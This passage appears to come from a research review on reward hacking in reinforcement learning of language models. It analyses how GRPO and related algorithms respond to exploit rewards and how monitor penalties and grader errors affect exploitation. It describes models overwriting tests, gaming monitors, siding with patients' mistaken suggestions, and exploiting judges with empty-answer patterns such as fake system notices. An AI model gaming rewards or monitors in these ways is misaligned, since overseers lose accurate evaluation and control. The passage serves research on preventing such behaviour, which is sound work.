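GRPO expresses how a response compares with its group as a number called the advantage. It subtracts the group's average reward and then divides by the group's standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) show in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, for a single response considered in isolation, the sign of the advantage alone determines whether the response becomes more or less likely, and the size of the advantage scales the change.

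Take a group of eight responses in which one exploit earns *r* and the other seven earn nothing. The mean is *r*/8, so the exploit lies 7*r*/8 above it. The standard deviation is √7 × *r*/8. Dividing one by the other leaves √7, or about 2.65, and *r* has disappeared. The exploit gets the same advantage whether it earns 0.01, 1 or 1,000. (Some software uses a slightly different formula for the standard deviation, which gives 2.47, but that number does not depend on *r* either.)

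*ViRA* (2026), a paper on training agents that work with very large images, proves that multiplying all the rewards in a group by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, leaves every GRPO advantage unchanged. Gao, Shi and colleagues (2026) note in *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* that in groups of two, the advantages depend only on which response scored higher. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, give an example with two responses that can each earn up to two points. The pairs of rewards (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 2) all produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71.

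GRPO still responds to how often an exploit succeeds, however. On average, plain policy gradient would equally reinforce an exploit that always earns 0.5 and one that earns 1 on half of its attempts, but GRPO would not. Suppose each exploit appears once in a group of eight attempts, and the other seven are honest and fail. The reliable exploit gets an advantage of 2.65 every time. The unreliable one gets 2.65 half of the time, and when it fails, all eight rewards are zero and the group provides no learning signal. The reliable exploit therefore gets twice as much reinforcement. An experimenter using GRPO could see a clear effect from changing how often an exploit succeeds and none from changing the size of its reward.

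The exploit's reward does matter when the group contains other successes. Suppose four honest attempts earn 1, three fail and earn 0, and one exploit earns 1 + *b*, where *b* is a bonus. With no bonus, the exploit's advantage is 0.77, the same as an honest success's. A bonus of 1 raises it to 1.89. A bonus of 10 raises it only to 2.62, because no response in a group of eight can exceed 2.65.

The bonus also changes the advantage of honest successes. An honest success earns 1, so its advantage turns negative once the group mean exceeds 1, which happens when the bonus exceeds 3. At a bonus of 10 its advantage is −0.25, and training makes correct solutions less likely whenever they share a group with the exploit. Very large rewards for an exploit can therefore speed its spread by suppressing correct solutions, even when they barely change the exploit's own advantage.

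A reduced reward has a similarly uneven effect. If the exploit earned only 0.25 in the same group, as under Countdown's largest penalty, its advantage would be −0.59 and training would discourage it. In a group where everything else failed, its advantage would still be 2.65. Under GRPO, this penalty should therefore discourage the exploit on puzzles that the policy can already solve and have no effect on those it never solves.

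Wang (2026), in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, observed the cancellation in training. Wang trained language-model agents on text-based household tasks, with a reward of 10 for completing a task. The agents also earned a small reward at each step for improving their predictions of what they would see next. An agent can exploit this extra reward by staying in predictable situations instead of doing the task. Whether Wang set the coefficient of the extra reward to 0.01, 0.03 or 0.1, the agents ended up completing at most 1% of tasks. The largest advantages were about 7.3, 9.1 and 7.2, with no trend as the coefficient rose tenfold. (They exceed 2.65 because Wang's software compared up to 200 steps at once, which allows values up to about 14.) Removing only the division by the standard deviation restored performance to that of agents trained without the extra reward.

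Early in training, most groups in this experiment contained no completed task, so small differences in the extra reward supplied most of the variation, and the division magnified them to full size. The coefficient cancels only when the extra reward supplies most of the variation. If some attempts in a group earn the task reward of 10, that reward supplies most of it instead, and the coefficient matters again. The cancellation would also weaken if the extra reward were so small that another source, such as Wang's penalty for invalid actions, supplied most of the variation.

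A KL penalty does not necessarily restore the effect of reward size. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) shows that GRPO with such a penalty and rewards of 0 or 1 settles at a fixed success rate, higher than the starting model's. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) points out that the final policy does not follow the exponential rule. Suppose honest attempts always fail, groups are very large, β is 1, and the penalty is not part of the reward being normalized. An exploit that starts at 1% of responses then settles at about 15%, whether it earns 1 or 10. Under the exponential rule, it would settle at 2.7% for a reward of 1 and 99.6% for a reward of 10.

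### Dr. GRPO and MO-GRPO

Liu, Chen and colleagues proposed an alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"), for reasons unrelated to exploits. GRPO gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail, because it divides by the standard deviation, which is small for those questions. They show that the standard policy gradient contains no such division, so Dr. GRPO drops it and uses only the reward minus the group mean. (It also drops a division by response length.) A lone exploit in a group of eight then has an advantage of 7*r*/8, which is proportional to its reward. More generally, *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, shows that subtracting the group mean is the same, up to a constant factor, as subtracting the average of the other responses' rewards. For an exploit, the reward minus that average estimates the premium from a single group.

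GRPO and Dr. GRPO also differ in how they treat rare behaviour. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) derives the average update when each reward is 0 or 1 and a response succeeds with probability *p*. In very large groups, the update is √(*p*(1 − *p*)) for GRPO and *p*(1 − *p*) for Dr. GRPO. If an exploit is the only thing that succeeds and it makes up 1% of responses, GRPO's update is about ten times as large. The difference is smaller in groups of eight, because 92% of them contain no exploit and produce no update. Nearly all the others contain exactly one exploit, which gets an advantage of 2.65. So while an exploit is rare and nothing else succeeds, GRPO behaves roughly like plain policy gradient with the update multiplied by 2.65, regardless of how much the exploit earns.

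*MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem, which arises when training adds several rewards together. GRPO mostly optimizes whichever reward varies most within the group. When the researchers trained models to translate English into readable Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and another for readability, one model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually answered in English instead, which scored 0.99 for readability in one example. Their method normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so that each has a similar influence regardless of its scale.

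MO-GRPO keeps a reward with a wide spread from dominating the others, but it also makes the size of a separate bonus irrelevant. Suppose the software records the ordinary reward of 1 for passing and the exploit's bonus *b* as two rewards in the mixed group above. Only one response in eight gets the bonus, so after normalization it adds 2.65 to the exploit's advantage whether *b* is 0.001 or 1,000, and adds nothing only if *b* is zero. The table compares the three methods on this group.

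| Bonus | Response | GRPO | Dr. GRPO | MO-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exploit | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 0 | Honest success | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| 1 | Exploit | 1.89 | 1.25 | 3.42 |
| 1 | Honest success | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| 10 | Exploit | 2.62 | 9.13 | 3.42 |
| 10 | Honest success | −0.25 | −0.88 | 0.40 |

The same experiment could produce three different dose-response curves, depending on the algorithm. With Dr. GRPO, the exploit's advantage rises linearly with the bonus. With GRPO, it rises and then levels off. With MO-GRPO, it jumps as soon as there is any bonus and then stays flat. These differences don't depend on the model's knowledge or goals, since the rewards are the same in all three cases. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a failure is an ordinary defect, unless the experimenters have checked that their algorithm turns differences in reward into differences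 in advantage.

Experimenters who want reward size to matter under GRPO can also apply a weight after normalization. *GDPO* normalizes rewards separately, as MO-GRPO does, then multiplies each result by a chosen weight. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) similarly uses a multiplier that varies between prompts. It applies the multiplier after the division, which would otherwise cancel it when rewards are 0 or 1. Even a weight that normalization doesn't cancel may not determine which behaviour becomes dominant. In experiments by Li and colleagues, lowering the weight of the easier reward delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it.

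### What the two-option model leaves out

These calculations use the average update, but real training estimates it from samples. If an exploit makes up 1% of responses and each step uses 256 responses, as in the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a step contains two or three exploits on average, and about 8% of steps contain none. The exploit can therefore take hold at quite different times in two runs with identical rewards, so comparing one run at each reward level could show a false trend or hide a real one.

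The formulas also ignore clipping, which limits how far training on one batch can shift a response's probability. Clipping has no effect if training uses each batch for only one update, as Gao and colleagues note. If the software reuses a batch several times, a response with a very large advantage reaches the limit sooner, which can weaken the effect of a large reward even under Dr. GRPO. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, may weaken it further because it divides each parameter's update by a running measure of how large its recent gradients were. Multiplying every reward by ten may therefore change little, but raising the exploit's reward relative to the honest response's still changes the direction of the update.

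The two-option model's most important omission is probably that a language model uses the same parameters for every task. In the two-option model, an exploit with a negative premium on easy problems disappears on those problems. In a language model, an update that encourages the exploit on hard problems may also make it more likely on easy ones. The success rate of honest attempts is also fixed in the two-option model, but training can raise it. An exploit that the judge accepts 60% of the time loses its premium once the policy solves 60% of the problems honestly. A larger reward can change whether the policy learns the exploit or the honest skill first, so it could affect the exploit's final rate as well as how quickly the policy reaches it, even without a KL penalty.

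## Does a larger reward for a shortcut make a model learn it more?

A larger reward often makes a model learn an exploit sooner, but the effect is seldom proportional to the reward, and sometimes the size makes no difference. Penalties have little effect until a detected exploit earns less than an honest failure, and beyond that point cheating can nearly disappear. These conclusions rest on few experiments. Many researchers have trained models in environments with loopholes, but only a handful have varied the size of the reward while holding everything else fixed, and some of those trained only one model at each size.

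### A bonus for a planted feature

Wang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They built the environment with an ordinary judge and a bonus α for an irrelevant feature, then used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on VerInstruct (instruction following) and HealthBench (health questions). Most runs used a bonus of 0.5, but they also tried 0.3 and 1.0 for two features, stock closing phrases such as "feel free" on HealthBench and a rigid three-part layout on VerInstruct. The table gives the training step at which each run reached onset and the step at which the feature reached a given prevalence.

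| Bonus | Wording: onset | Wording: 20% | Wording: 60% | Layout: onset | Layout: 20% | Layout: 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 133 | 139 | 168 | 316 | 171 | 311 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 93 | 111 | 301 | 171 | 311 |
| 1.0 | 70 | 80 | 100 | 262 | 169 | 312 |

Under plain policy gradient, the time a model takes to learn an exploit is inversely proportional to the bonus for it. A bonus 3.3 times as large should therefore have moved the onset of the wording exploit from step 133 to about step 40, but the onset came at step 70. For the layout exploit, the same increase moved the onset by only 17%.

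Part of these shifts may come from the definition of onset, which requires a gap of 0.08 to 0.12 between the average proxy reward and the average ordinary score. Each response with the feature adds the bonus, α, to the total gap. If the thresholds stayed the same throughout, a gap of 0.08 required 27% of responses to have the feature at a bonus of 0.3, but only 8% at a bonus of 1.0. This could explain the whole shift for the layout, which reached 20% and 30% prevalence at almost the same steps whatever the bonus. The result for the wording is less affected by this problem, because the step at which it reached 20% prevalence also moved, from 139 to 80. But prevalence is an imperfect measure too, because Wang and colleagues count the feature only among high-scoring responses, and a larger bonus lifts more responses with the feature into that group.

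They also seem to have trained only one model at each bonus, since they report no spread between repeated runs. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives an idea of how much runs can differ by chance. It trained models on coding problems with loopholes, running each of eight training recipes ten times with different random seeds. When the median onset of five runs was used to predict the median of the other five, the prediction was off by 24% on average, and single runs should vary more than medians. For the wording, the onset fell by 32% from the smallest bonus to the middle one and by 23% from there to the largest, so either drop alone could be chance. If the bonus had no effect, the three onsets would still fall in the expected order one time in six.

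### Finding an exploit and spreading it

Once the exploit reached 20%, its growth depended even less on the size of the bonus. The wording went from 20% to 60% in 29, 18 and 20 steps at the three bonus sizes, and the layout went from 20% to 30% in 140, 140 and 143 steps.

Wang and colleagues call the speed of this growth exploitability and argue that it depends on how hard the pattern is to produce. To test this, they asked the untrained Qwen3-4B for each of their four planted features 300 times. It produced the wording every time, a blessing or friendly closing 99% of the time, self-praise 95% of the time, and the layout 66% of the time. The layout was also the only feature that spread slowly after onset.

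This is a plausible reason for the layout's slow growth, although it rests on a single difficult pattern. It doesn't explain why the size of the bonus made so little difference, because under plain policy gradient a larger bonus would speed up learning of a difficult pattern too. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a likelier cause. Suppose the ordinary scores in a group have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the feature is unrelated to quality. When 5% of responses have the feature, raising the bonus from 0.3 to 1.0 multiplies their advantage over the other responses by 2.4. When half of them have it, the same increase multiplies the advantage by only 1.5, because the bonus then accounts for most of the variation in the group's scores. The size of the bonus should therefore affect the onset more than the later growth. That roughly fits the wording, for which onset came 1.9 times as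 early and the later rise was about 1.5 times as fast. It doesn't fit the layout, which showed no change, so the pattern's difficulty may have determined how fast the model learned it.

How early the model found a feature, which Wang and colleagues call discoverability, varied far more between features than between bonus sizes. With the bonus fixed at 0.5, onset ranged from step 68 for the friendly tone on HealthBench to step 478 for self-praise on VerInstruct. In two of the eight combinations of feature and task, the model never took up the feature. They suggest that the feature was too rare in those tasks for the model to find in time.

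They relate when a feature takes hold to how often it appears in successful responses early in training. For the first 60 steps, they computed an odds ratio by dividing the odds that a successful response had the feature by the odds that an unsuccessful one did. A ratio above 1 means that the feature was more common in successful responses. Self-praise had ratios of 0.53 and 0.57 on the two tasks and was the last feature to take hold on both. On HealthBench, the friendly tone had a ratio of 1.02 and took hold first. They suggest that training on the ordinary score already makes good responses more common, and that features which tend to appear in those responses spread with them.

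Within each task, the three exploited features follow this order exactly, but that is only six runs. Wang and colleagues also say the relationship holds at every bonus size, but their figures do not clearly support this. At a bonus of 0.3, the wording had a lower odds ratio than the layout (0.79 against 0.88), yet its onset came 183 steps earlier. The same reversal appears at a bonus of 1.0. Since the two features belong to different tasks, the odds ratio may still predict the order of onset within one task, but it does not reliably predict the order across tasks.

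### A tenfold change with no effect

In Wang's household-task experiment, a tenfold change in the extra reward for prediction made no difference, and the agents ended up failing almost every task at all three coefficients. This reward was an auxiliary signal of a kind developers add to speed up learning, not a planted cheat. The agents still exploited it, and by the end they predicted their surroundings perfectly but used up all 50 steps of each episode without finishing the task.

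Removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation restored success to 51.6%, compared with 49.5% for agents trained without the extra reward. The sweep was small, with one run at each of the two lower coefficients and two runs at 0.1. But collapse also occurred with larger and smaller models and with other group sizes, so it was not limited to those few runs. Wang did not repeat the sweep without the division, so the experiment does not show whether the coefficient would have mattered in that case.

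In a control run, Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, which the agents could not influence. Success still fell to 23.4%, although it never reached zero. So some of the collapse came from amplified noise, and only the rest from agents exploiting the reward by learning to be predictable.

Wang also lowered the coefficient during training. In one run, it fell gradually to zero. Performance had begun to collapse by the time the coefficient reached about 0.07, and it did not recover over about 30 more steps with almost no extra reward. In another run, the extra reward ended before performance began to decline, and the agents finished at 40.1%. The timing of the reward mattered in this experiment even though its size did not, and removing the reward did not undo what the agents had learned from it.

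### Making the exploit pay less

Several researchers have instead lowered the reward for shortcuts by adding penalties, as Khalifa and colleagues did in Countdown. A simple program can detect every exploit in Countdown, but most penalties depend on a monitor, a separate model or classifier that estimates whether a response is an exploit. *hacktrace* (2026) describes training runs in which Qwen3-8B earned 1 for passing the visible tests of a coding problem, minus λ times the monitor's suspicion score, which ranges from 0 to 1. An honest attempt that fails the tests and gets a suspicion score of 0 earns 0.

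| λ | Reward for a shortcut that the monitor is certain about | Cheating after 120 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 53–81% |
| 1 | 0 | 30–39% |
| 2 | −1 | 1–5% |
| 10 | −9 | 1–5% |

The ranges for λ = 0.5 and 1 cover two different monitors, while those for 2 and 10 come from the *hacktrace* monitor alone. Doubling λ from 1 to 2 removed most of the cheating, and raising it further to 10 changed little. When λ is 1 or less, a detected shortcut can still score higher than an honest failure, which is the only alternative to cheating on problems the model cannot solve. The λ needed to remove cheating also depends on the length of training. In longer runs with λ = 1, cheating eventually fell to zero under the *hacktrace* monitor, but about half of attempts still involved cheating under the other monitor.

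Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found a similar boundary in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, and ran every setting with ten random seeds. They trained Qwen3-4B on programming problems. The prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would check the answer, and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own run_tests(). A response earned a reward of 0.5 if its code compiled and another 3 if it passed. Without a monitor, all ten runs ended in reward hacking.

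The penalty was 0.5, 1 or 2 times the reward for passing, so a detected exploit earned 2, 0.5 or −2.5, compared with 0.5 for an honest failure. The lightest penalty did not reduce the exploit at all, and heavier ones suppressed it more often. But when the penalty grew with the monitor's suspicion score and used the largest multiplier, the model almost stopped producing correct programs in 40% of runs. Wong and colleagues count these runs as failures too, because the model was in effect gaming the monitor.

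The monitor's accuracy also changes the average reward for an exploit. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors of known accuracy by randomly flipping some of the true labels. With a penalty of 3 and a monitor that is right 90% of the time, an exploit earns an average of 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8. Honest attempts lose reward too, because the monitor wrongly flags 10% of them. The table extends this calculation to other accuracies, assuming that 35% of honest attempts succeed, which was roughly the rate when exploits broke out.

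| Monitor accuracy | Exploit | Honest attempt | Exploit premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 3.50 | 1.55 | 1.95 |
| 50% | 2.00 | 0.05 | 1.95 |
| 70% | 1.40 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 1.25 | −0.45 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.55 | −1.05 |

A monitor that guesses at random does not change the premium, since it penalises honest and dishonest responses equally often. As accuracy rose, hacking became less common and performance improved, broadly in line with the calculation. But only about 20% of honest attempts succeeded at the start of training, so even at 90% accuracy, hacking and honest attempts had the same expected reward. Which one the policy learns may then depend on whether it improves at programming before it finds the exploit.

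Real monitors did worse than simulated ones of similar accuracy because their mistakes follow a pattern that the policy can learn. As the policy shifts towards exploits that the monitor misses, the average penalty shrinks, so the payoff during training no longer matches the one the experimenters set at the start.

Screening, an alternative to penalties, drops flagged responses from training. The policy is therefore not penalised for a detected exploit, and it still receives the full 3.5 for an undetected one. Screening reduces how often training reinforces the exploit but never discourages it. In the runs by Wong and colleagues, exploits still got through when they screened with a probe, a classifier that reads the model's internal activity, and screening with a language-model judge was no better than penalising.

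A model can also learn an exploit that earns less reward than honest success. In a medical chat task, Wong and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for an answer that agreed with a physician's and 0.5 for a wrong answer that agreed with the patient's mistaken suggestion. The model, Qwen3-4B, learned to side with the patient. They describe this strategy as suboptimal, which is true only for a model that knows the right answer. Qwen3-4B initially answered about a quarter of the training questions correctly, so an honest attempt earned an average reward of about 0.25, half as much as agreeing with the patient.

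All these penalties apply to the exploit itself. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) tests broader penalties in simulated rule systems where the model gains or loses points for various outcomes. Multiplying only the losses by factors from 0 to 20 did not stop the search for loopholes. As long as the rules left some reward available, training kept adapting the policy towards loopholes that satisfied the stricter terms. A loophole that avoids the penalised outcomes can still earn reward after a general increase in penalties.

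### The same payoff under different algorithms

If the algorithm determines how much a reward's size matters, the same reward should produce different amounts of exploitation under different algorithms. Yao, Wang and colleagues tested this in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), using models that answer questions about images. The models were supposed to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones, but the reward was +5 for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. The table shows the share of responses that a much larger model judged to be reward hacking.

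| Algorithm | Reward hacking, models of 2 to 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 48–53% at all sizes |
| RLOO | 67–68% at all sizes |
| DAPO | 67% at 2 billion, 49% at 4 billion, 46% at 8 billion |

RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group and does not divide by the standard deviation. In a group of eight where one response contains a refusal phrase, that response gets an advantage of 6 under RLOO and 2.65 under GRPO. Yao and colleagues suggest that normalization dilutes extreme rewards and slows exploitation. But normalization cannot fully explain the difference, because DAPO also divides by the standard deviation and did as badly as RLOO at the smallest size. DAPO is a variant of GRPO with looser limits on how far an update can raise a response's probability.

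In the household tasks, the ranking was reversed. GRPO collapsed, whereas RLOO agents completed 40.6% of tasks with the same prediction reward and 44.8% without it. The two results are compatible because GRPO's division gives every group's rewards the same spread, which shrinks a difference of 6 and enlarges a difference of 0.01. GRPO is therefore relatively safe when the reward for an exploit is very large and relatively dangerous when it is close to zero, and neither ranking shows which algorithm resists exploits better in general.

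The evidence so far suggests that the size of an exploit's reward often affects when a model learns the exploit, but that the effect is seldom proportional to the reward. A stronger claim would need an experiment that varies the exploit's reward under an algorithm that preserves differences in reward size, with about ten runs at each level and a measure of the exploit's prevalence that does not depend on its reward. None of the experiments above meets all three requirements.

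## Does a more exploitable environment teach more exploiting?

Training in a more exploitable environment often teaches a model to exploit more, but the grader's overall error rate doesn't reliably predict how much more. In one arithmetic experiment, a grader that accepted half of all wrong answers at random did little harm, while a grader that accepted wrong answers only if they contained the word "python" left the model unable to do the task. The model could learn to include "python" in its answers, but it couldn't learn to trigger random errors. Whether a model learns an exploit also depends on how often it already produces the exploit and how many tasks reward it.

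### Fourteen planted exploits

Lyu and colleagues tried to predict which flaw in a language-model judge a policy would exploit first. They collected 14 kinds of empty answer, which they call patterns. Besides the lone opening brace and "Thought process:", these include a fake system notice and a promise of a proof that never follows. Of the seven judges, xVerify accepted each pattern on at most 0.4% of problems, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct accepted the promise of a proof on 90%.

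The policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, wrote such answers on its own in only 19 of 174,760 responses, too few for reinforcement learning to find in a short run. Lyu and colleagues therefore added the patterns beforehand by training the policy to imitate 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with the patterns. Each pattern made up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples. They rotated these percentages across three starting policies, so that every pattern appeared once at each percentage while each judge's acceptance rate for it stayed the same. This let them separate the effect of how often the policy produces a pattern from that of how often the judge accepts it.

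They then ran GRPO 36 times, for 300 steps each. Four of the judges graded all three starting policies on both hard and easy mathematics problems, which gave 24 runs. The other three judges graded them on hard problems only, which gave nine more. The last three runs were controls whose policy had seen no planted patterns.

### Exposure predicts the first exploit

A pattern can earn reward only if the policy produces it and the judge accepts it. Exposure combines the two:

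exposure = starting propensity × acceptance rate

The starting propensity is the share of responses that show the pattern before reinforcement learning begins. In one run, the policy wrote a lone opening brace in 2.46% of responses, and the judge accepted it on 69% of problems, which gives an exposure of 0.0246 × 0.69 = 0.017. With 256 responses per training step, the brace should earn about 4.3 rewards per step at the start. "Thought process:" had a higher acceptance rate, 86%, but a starting propensity of only 0.66%, so it should earn about 1.5 rewards per step, and the policy exploited the brace first.

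The policy learned an exploit in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploit it learned had the highest exposure (acceptance rate times starting propensity) in all 12 runs, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6 and the highest starting propensity in only 2. In five runs, it was highest on neither factor. Acceptance rate was still a good guide to whether the policy would exploit a pattern at all. In the first 24 runs, an exploited pattern had a higher exposure than an unexploited one in 97.4% of comparisons, compared with 93.7% for acceptance rate alone and 84.7% for starting propensity.

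Exposure also predicted when the exploit took hold. Onset was almost inversely proportional to exposure, with a slope of −1.03 on a log-log plot, where exact inverse proportion would give −1. On the fitted line, an exploit that earns two rewards per step at the start takes hold at about step 140, and one that earns four takes hold at about step 70. This relationship resembles the time-to-takeover formula for a rare exploit, except that the formula uses the exploit premium instead of the acceptance rate.

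The difference helps explain why exploits took hold in 12 of the 21 runs with planted patterns on hard problems and in none of the 12 runs on easy ones. Some patterns on easy problems had exposures as high as 9.4 rewards per step but did not spread. Early in training, the three exploitable judges accepted 61% to 67% of all responses to easy problems, so an accepted exploit scored little above its group's average. They accepted only 19% to 23% on hard problems, where an accepted exploit had about 2.6 times the advantage it had on easy ones. When Lyu and colleagues subtracted the acceptance rate of ordinary responses from that of the pattern, the 97.4% rose to 99.3%. The hard and easy problems also came from different sources, so difficulty may not explain the whole contrast.

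Grading ordinary answers accurately did not protect a judge from being exploited. Huang and colleagues had earlier fine-tuned DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B to grade mathematics. The fine-tuned judge, R1-Distill-Verifier, was more accurate than the original on the policy's own answers (97.9% against 93.3%), but the policy exploited it in all three runs on hard problems and exploited the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted the lone brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

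### Two patterns at a time

Planting 14 patterns at once replaced about a quarter of the examples the policy imitated. In six further runs, Lyu and colleagues planted only two patterns per run, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. They chose pairs in which one pattern was more frequent and the other was more acceptable to the judge, and recorded their predictions before training. The table shows the first run for each pair.

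| Pattern | Starting propensity | Acceptance rate | Expected rewards per step | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boast of advanced analysis | 2.1% | 61% | 3.3 | Step 60 |
| Promise of a proof | 0.6% | 90% | 1.4 | None |
| Opening brace | 2.5% | 69% | 4.3 | Step 40 |
| "Thought process:" | 0.7% | 86% | 1.5 | Step 50 |
| Promise of a proof | 1.4% | 90% | 3.2 | Step 60 |
| Fake system notice | 1.9% | 30% | 1.4 | None |

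The pattern with the higher exposure came first in all six runs. In each pair it had more than twice the exposure of the other, so the experiment does not show how well exposure predicts the order when the two are closer. Onset always fell within the predicted range, but the ranges were wide, such as step 33 to step 117 for the opening brace in the table. The exploits also always took hold earlier than the central prediction, at 62% to 73% of the predicted step.

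In three of the six runs, the other pattern had replaced the first exploit by step 300. At the start, the average acceptance rate in a group was about 21%, so both patterns grew, and the more frequent one earned rewards faster. Once the opening brace filled most groups, the average approached the brace's own acceptance rate of 69%. "Thought process:", at 86%, was still above the average and kept growing. In all six runs where a second exploit took hold, including three from the earlier experiments, it had a higher acceptance rate than the first. However, a second exploit can take over only if the policy is still producing it by the time the first is common. In the first run in the table, the promise of a proof had disappeared from the policy's responses before it could take over.

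### Closing one loophole

Exposure also helps predict what happens when developers fix a flaw. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs, using a rule to block one pattern in each. In two runs they blocked the pattern the judge accepted most often, and the policy exploited the same pattern as it had in the original runs. In the other two they blocked the pattern the policy had exploited first, and it began exploiting a different one only 10 and 20 steps later than the original onset.

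Exposure correctly predicted the first exploit in three of these four runs, while acceptance rate did so in none. In the fourth, exposure wrongly predicted the fake system notice, which stayed flat despite high exposure because it had almost no premium.

There is weaker evidence that planting a pattern more often makes the policy more likely to exploit it. In the first 24 runs, the policy learned to exploit the pattern in none of the 112 run-and-pattern combinations planted at 0.3%, 2 of the 112 at 1.2%, and 7 of the 112 at 4.0%. This trend is in the expected direction, but its *p*-value was 0.056 after correction for testing several hypotheses, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The test had little power because the nine cases came from only four patterns. The policy also learned an exploit in all three runs with planted patterns that were matched to control runs, and in none of the three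 controls.

These results come from one small policy in short runs, and the 12 successes in the main experiment all began from three starting policies. The two-pattern runs are less limited in this second way, because each had its own starting policy. The experimenters also supplied every exploit. A larger model might find exploits outside the 14 patterns, and an audit can't measure the exposure of an exploit that nobody has thought of.

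### Making a loophole harder to use

An environment can also be less exploitable because its loophole takes more work. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (Wang, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the answer leaked in the prompt. The simplest version gave the answer directly, and the others made the model work it out in one, two or three steps, for instance from 3 × 3 + 3 for an answer of 12. The leak was always correct, so using it properly earned the full reward.

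With the direct leak, the model reached nearly full reward within a few training steps. Each additional step of arithmetic delayed this, but all four versions ended close to the maximum. The extra work probably lowered the share of early attempts in which the model used the leak successfully, and so lowered the exposure. It did not lower the reward for succeeding, and the model had time to learn. (The curves record total reward, which includes problems the model solved honestly, so they do not give the rate of cheating directly.)

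Making a loophole more awkward to exploit may therefore only delay its discovery. The delay still helps if training stops first, or if the model learns to solve the problems honestly in the meantime.

### Random errors and errors a policy can trigger

Studies that vary a grader's error rate appear to disagree about how much errors matter. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, surveyed 58 studies and found that most of the conflict disappears once random errors are separated from errors that the policy can trigger. Suppose a grader wrongly accepts a share *a* of wrong answers and wrongly rejects a share *b* of correct ones, both at random. A correct answer then earns 1 − *b* on average and a wrong one earns *a*. The advantage of being correct is

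*J* = 1 − *a* − *b*

If the grader accepts half of wrong answers and rejects no correct ones, *J* is 0.5. Learning should be slower, but it still moves towards correct answers, because no kind of wrong answer earns more than any other. In one experiment in the survey, Lv and colleagues reversed the grader's verdict on 40% of questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72% on a mathematics test, compared with 76% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B was less tolerant and collapsed when they reversed 30%.

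In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of error directly. They trained models to add and subtract decimal numbers, using graders that accepted all correct answers and some wrong ones. The table gives the percentage of test questions the trained models answered correctly on one attempt.

| Wrong answers that the grader accepts | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
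|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| A random 20% | 84.0 | 89.7 |
| A random 50% | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Those within 10% of the correct answer | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Those containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

The two trigger words had different effects because they came with different habits. The models put "Certainly" at the start of an otherwise ordinary solution. They kept some of their arithmetic but stopped improving, since every response now earned full reward. With "python", they wrote code for the calculation and then made up its output because they couldn't run it.

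Even among grader errors of one kind, the number at the start of training did not reliably predict how well the models would perform. When the grader accepted answers that were too high or too low by up to a set amount, performance levelled off. Egashira and colleagues then made it accept errors in only one direction, which halved the range of wrong answers it accepted. The models did worse, especially OLMo, probably because they had learned to overestimate or underestimate consistently.

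*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) also found that the damage depended on the kind of fault. It introduced seven faulty graders, each with an error at one stage of computing the reward, and compared training on a faulty grader with training on the exact reward. Training on one grader that accepted responses too readily lowered the true reward in every repeated run. The policy exploited another over-accepting grader, which was built differently, even more.

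### Accepting the same exploit less often

Egashira and colleagues also varied how often the grader accepted a single exploit, which comes closest to a dose test of exploitability. When the grader accepted every response containing "python", training collapsed. When it accepted such responses 80% of the time, learning was much slower but did not collapse completely. Qwen got worse at first and began to recover after about step 100. At 50%, neither model exploited the word, and both learned almost as well as with an exact grader. For the triggers that had caused a plateau, performance also improved as the acceptance rate fell.

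The exploit premium probably explains this sharp change. The models initially solved about 20% of the problems but could learn to solve about 90%, so honest work could eventually earn more reward than an exploit accepted half of the time, but never more than one accepted every time.

Using an exact grader for some training steps also makes the environment less exploitable. One exact step in ten removed most of the damage from errors that had caused a plateau. Errors that had caused a collapse still caused one at that rate, though more slowly, and preventing it took one exact step in two. In most cases the models kept using the trigger, but they learned to combine it with correct reasoning, which satisfied both graders, so the exploit no longer did harm.

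### When only some users or tasks reward the exploit

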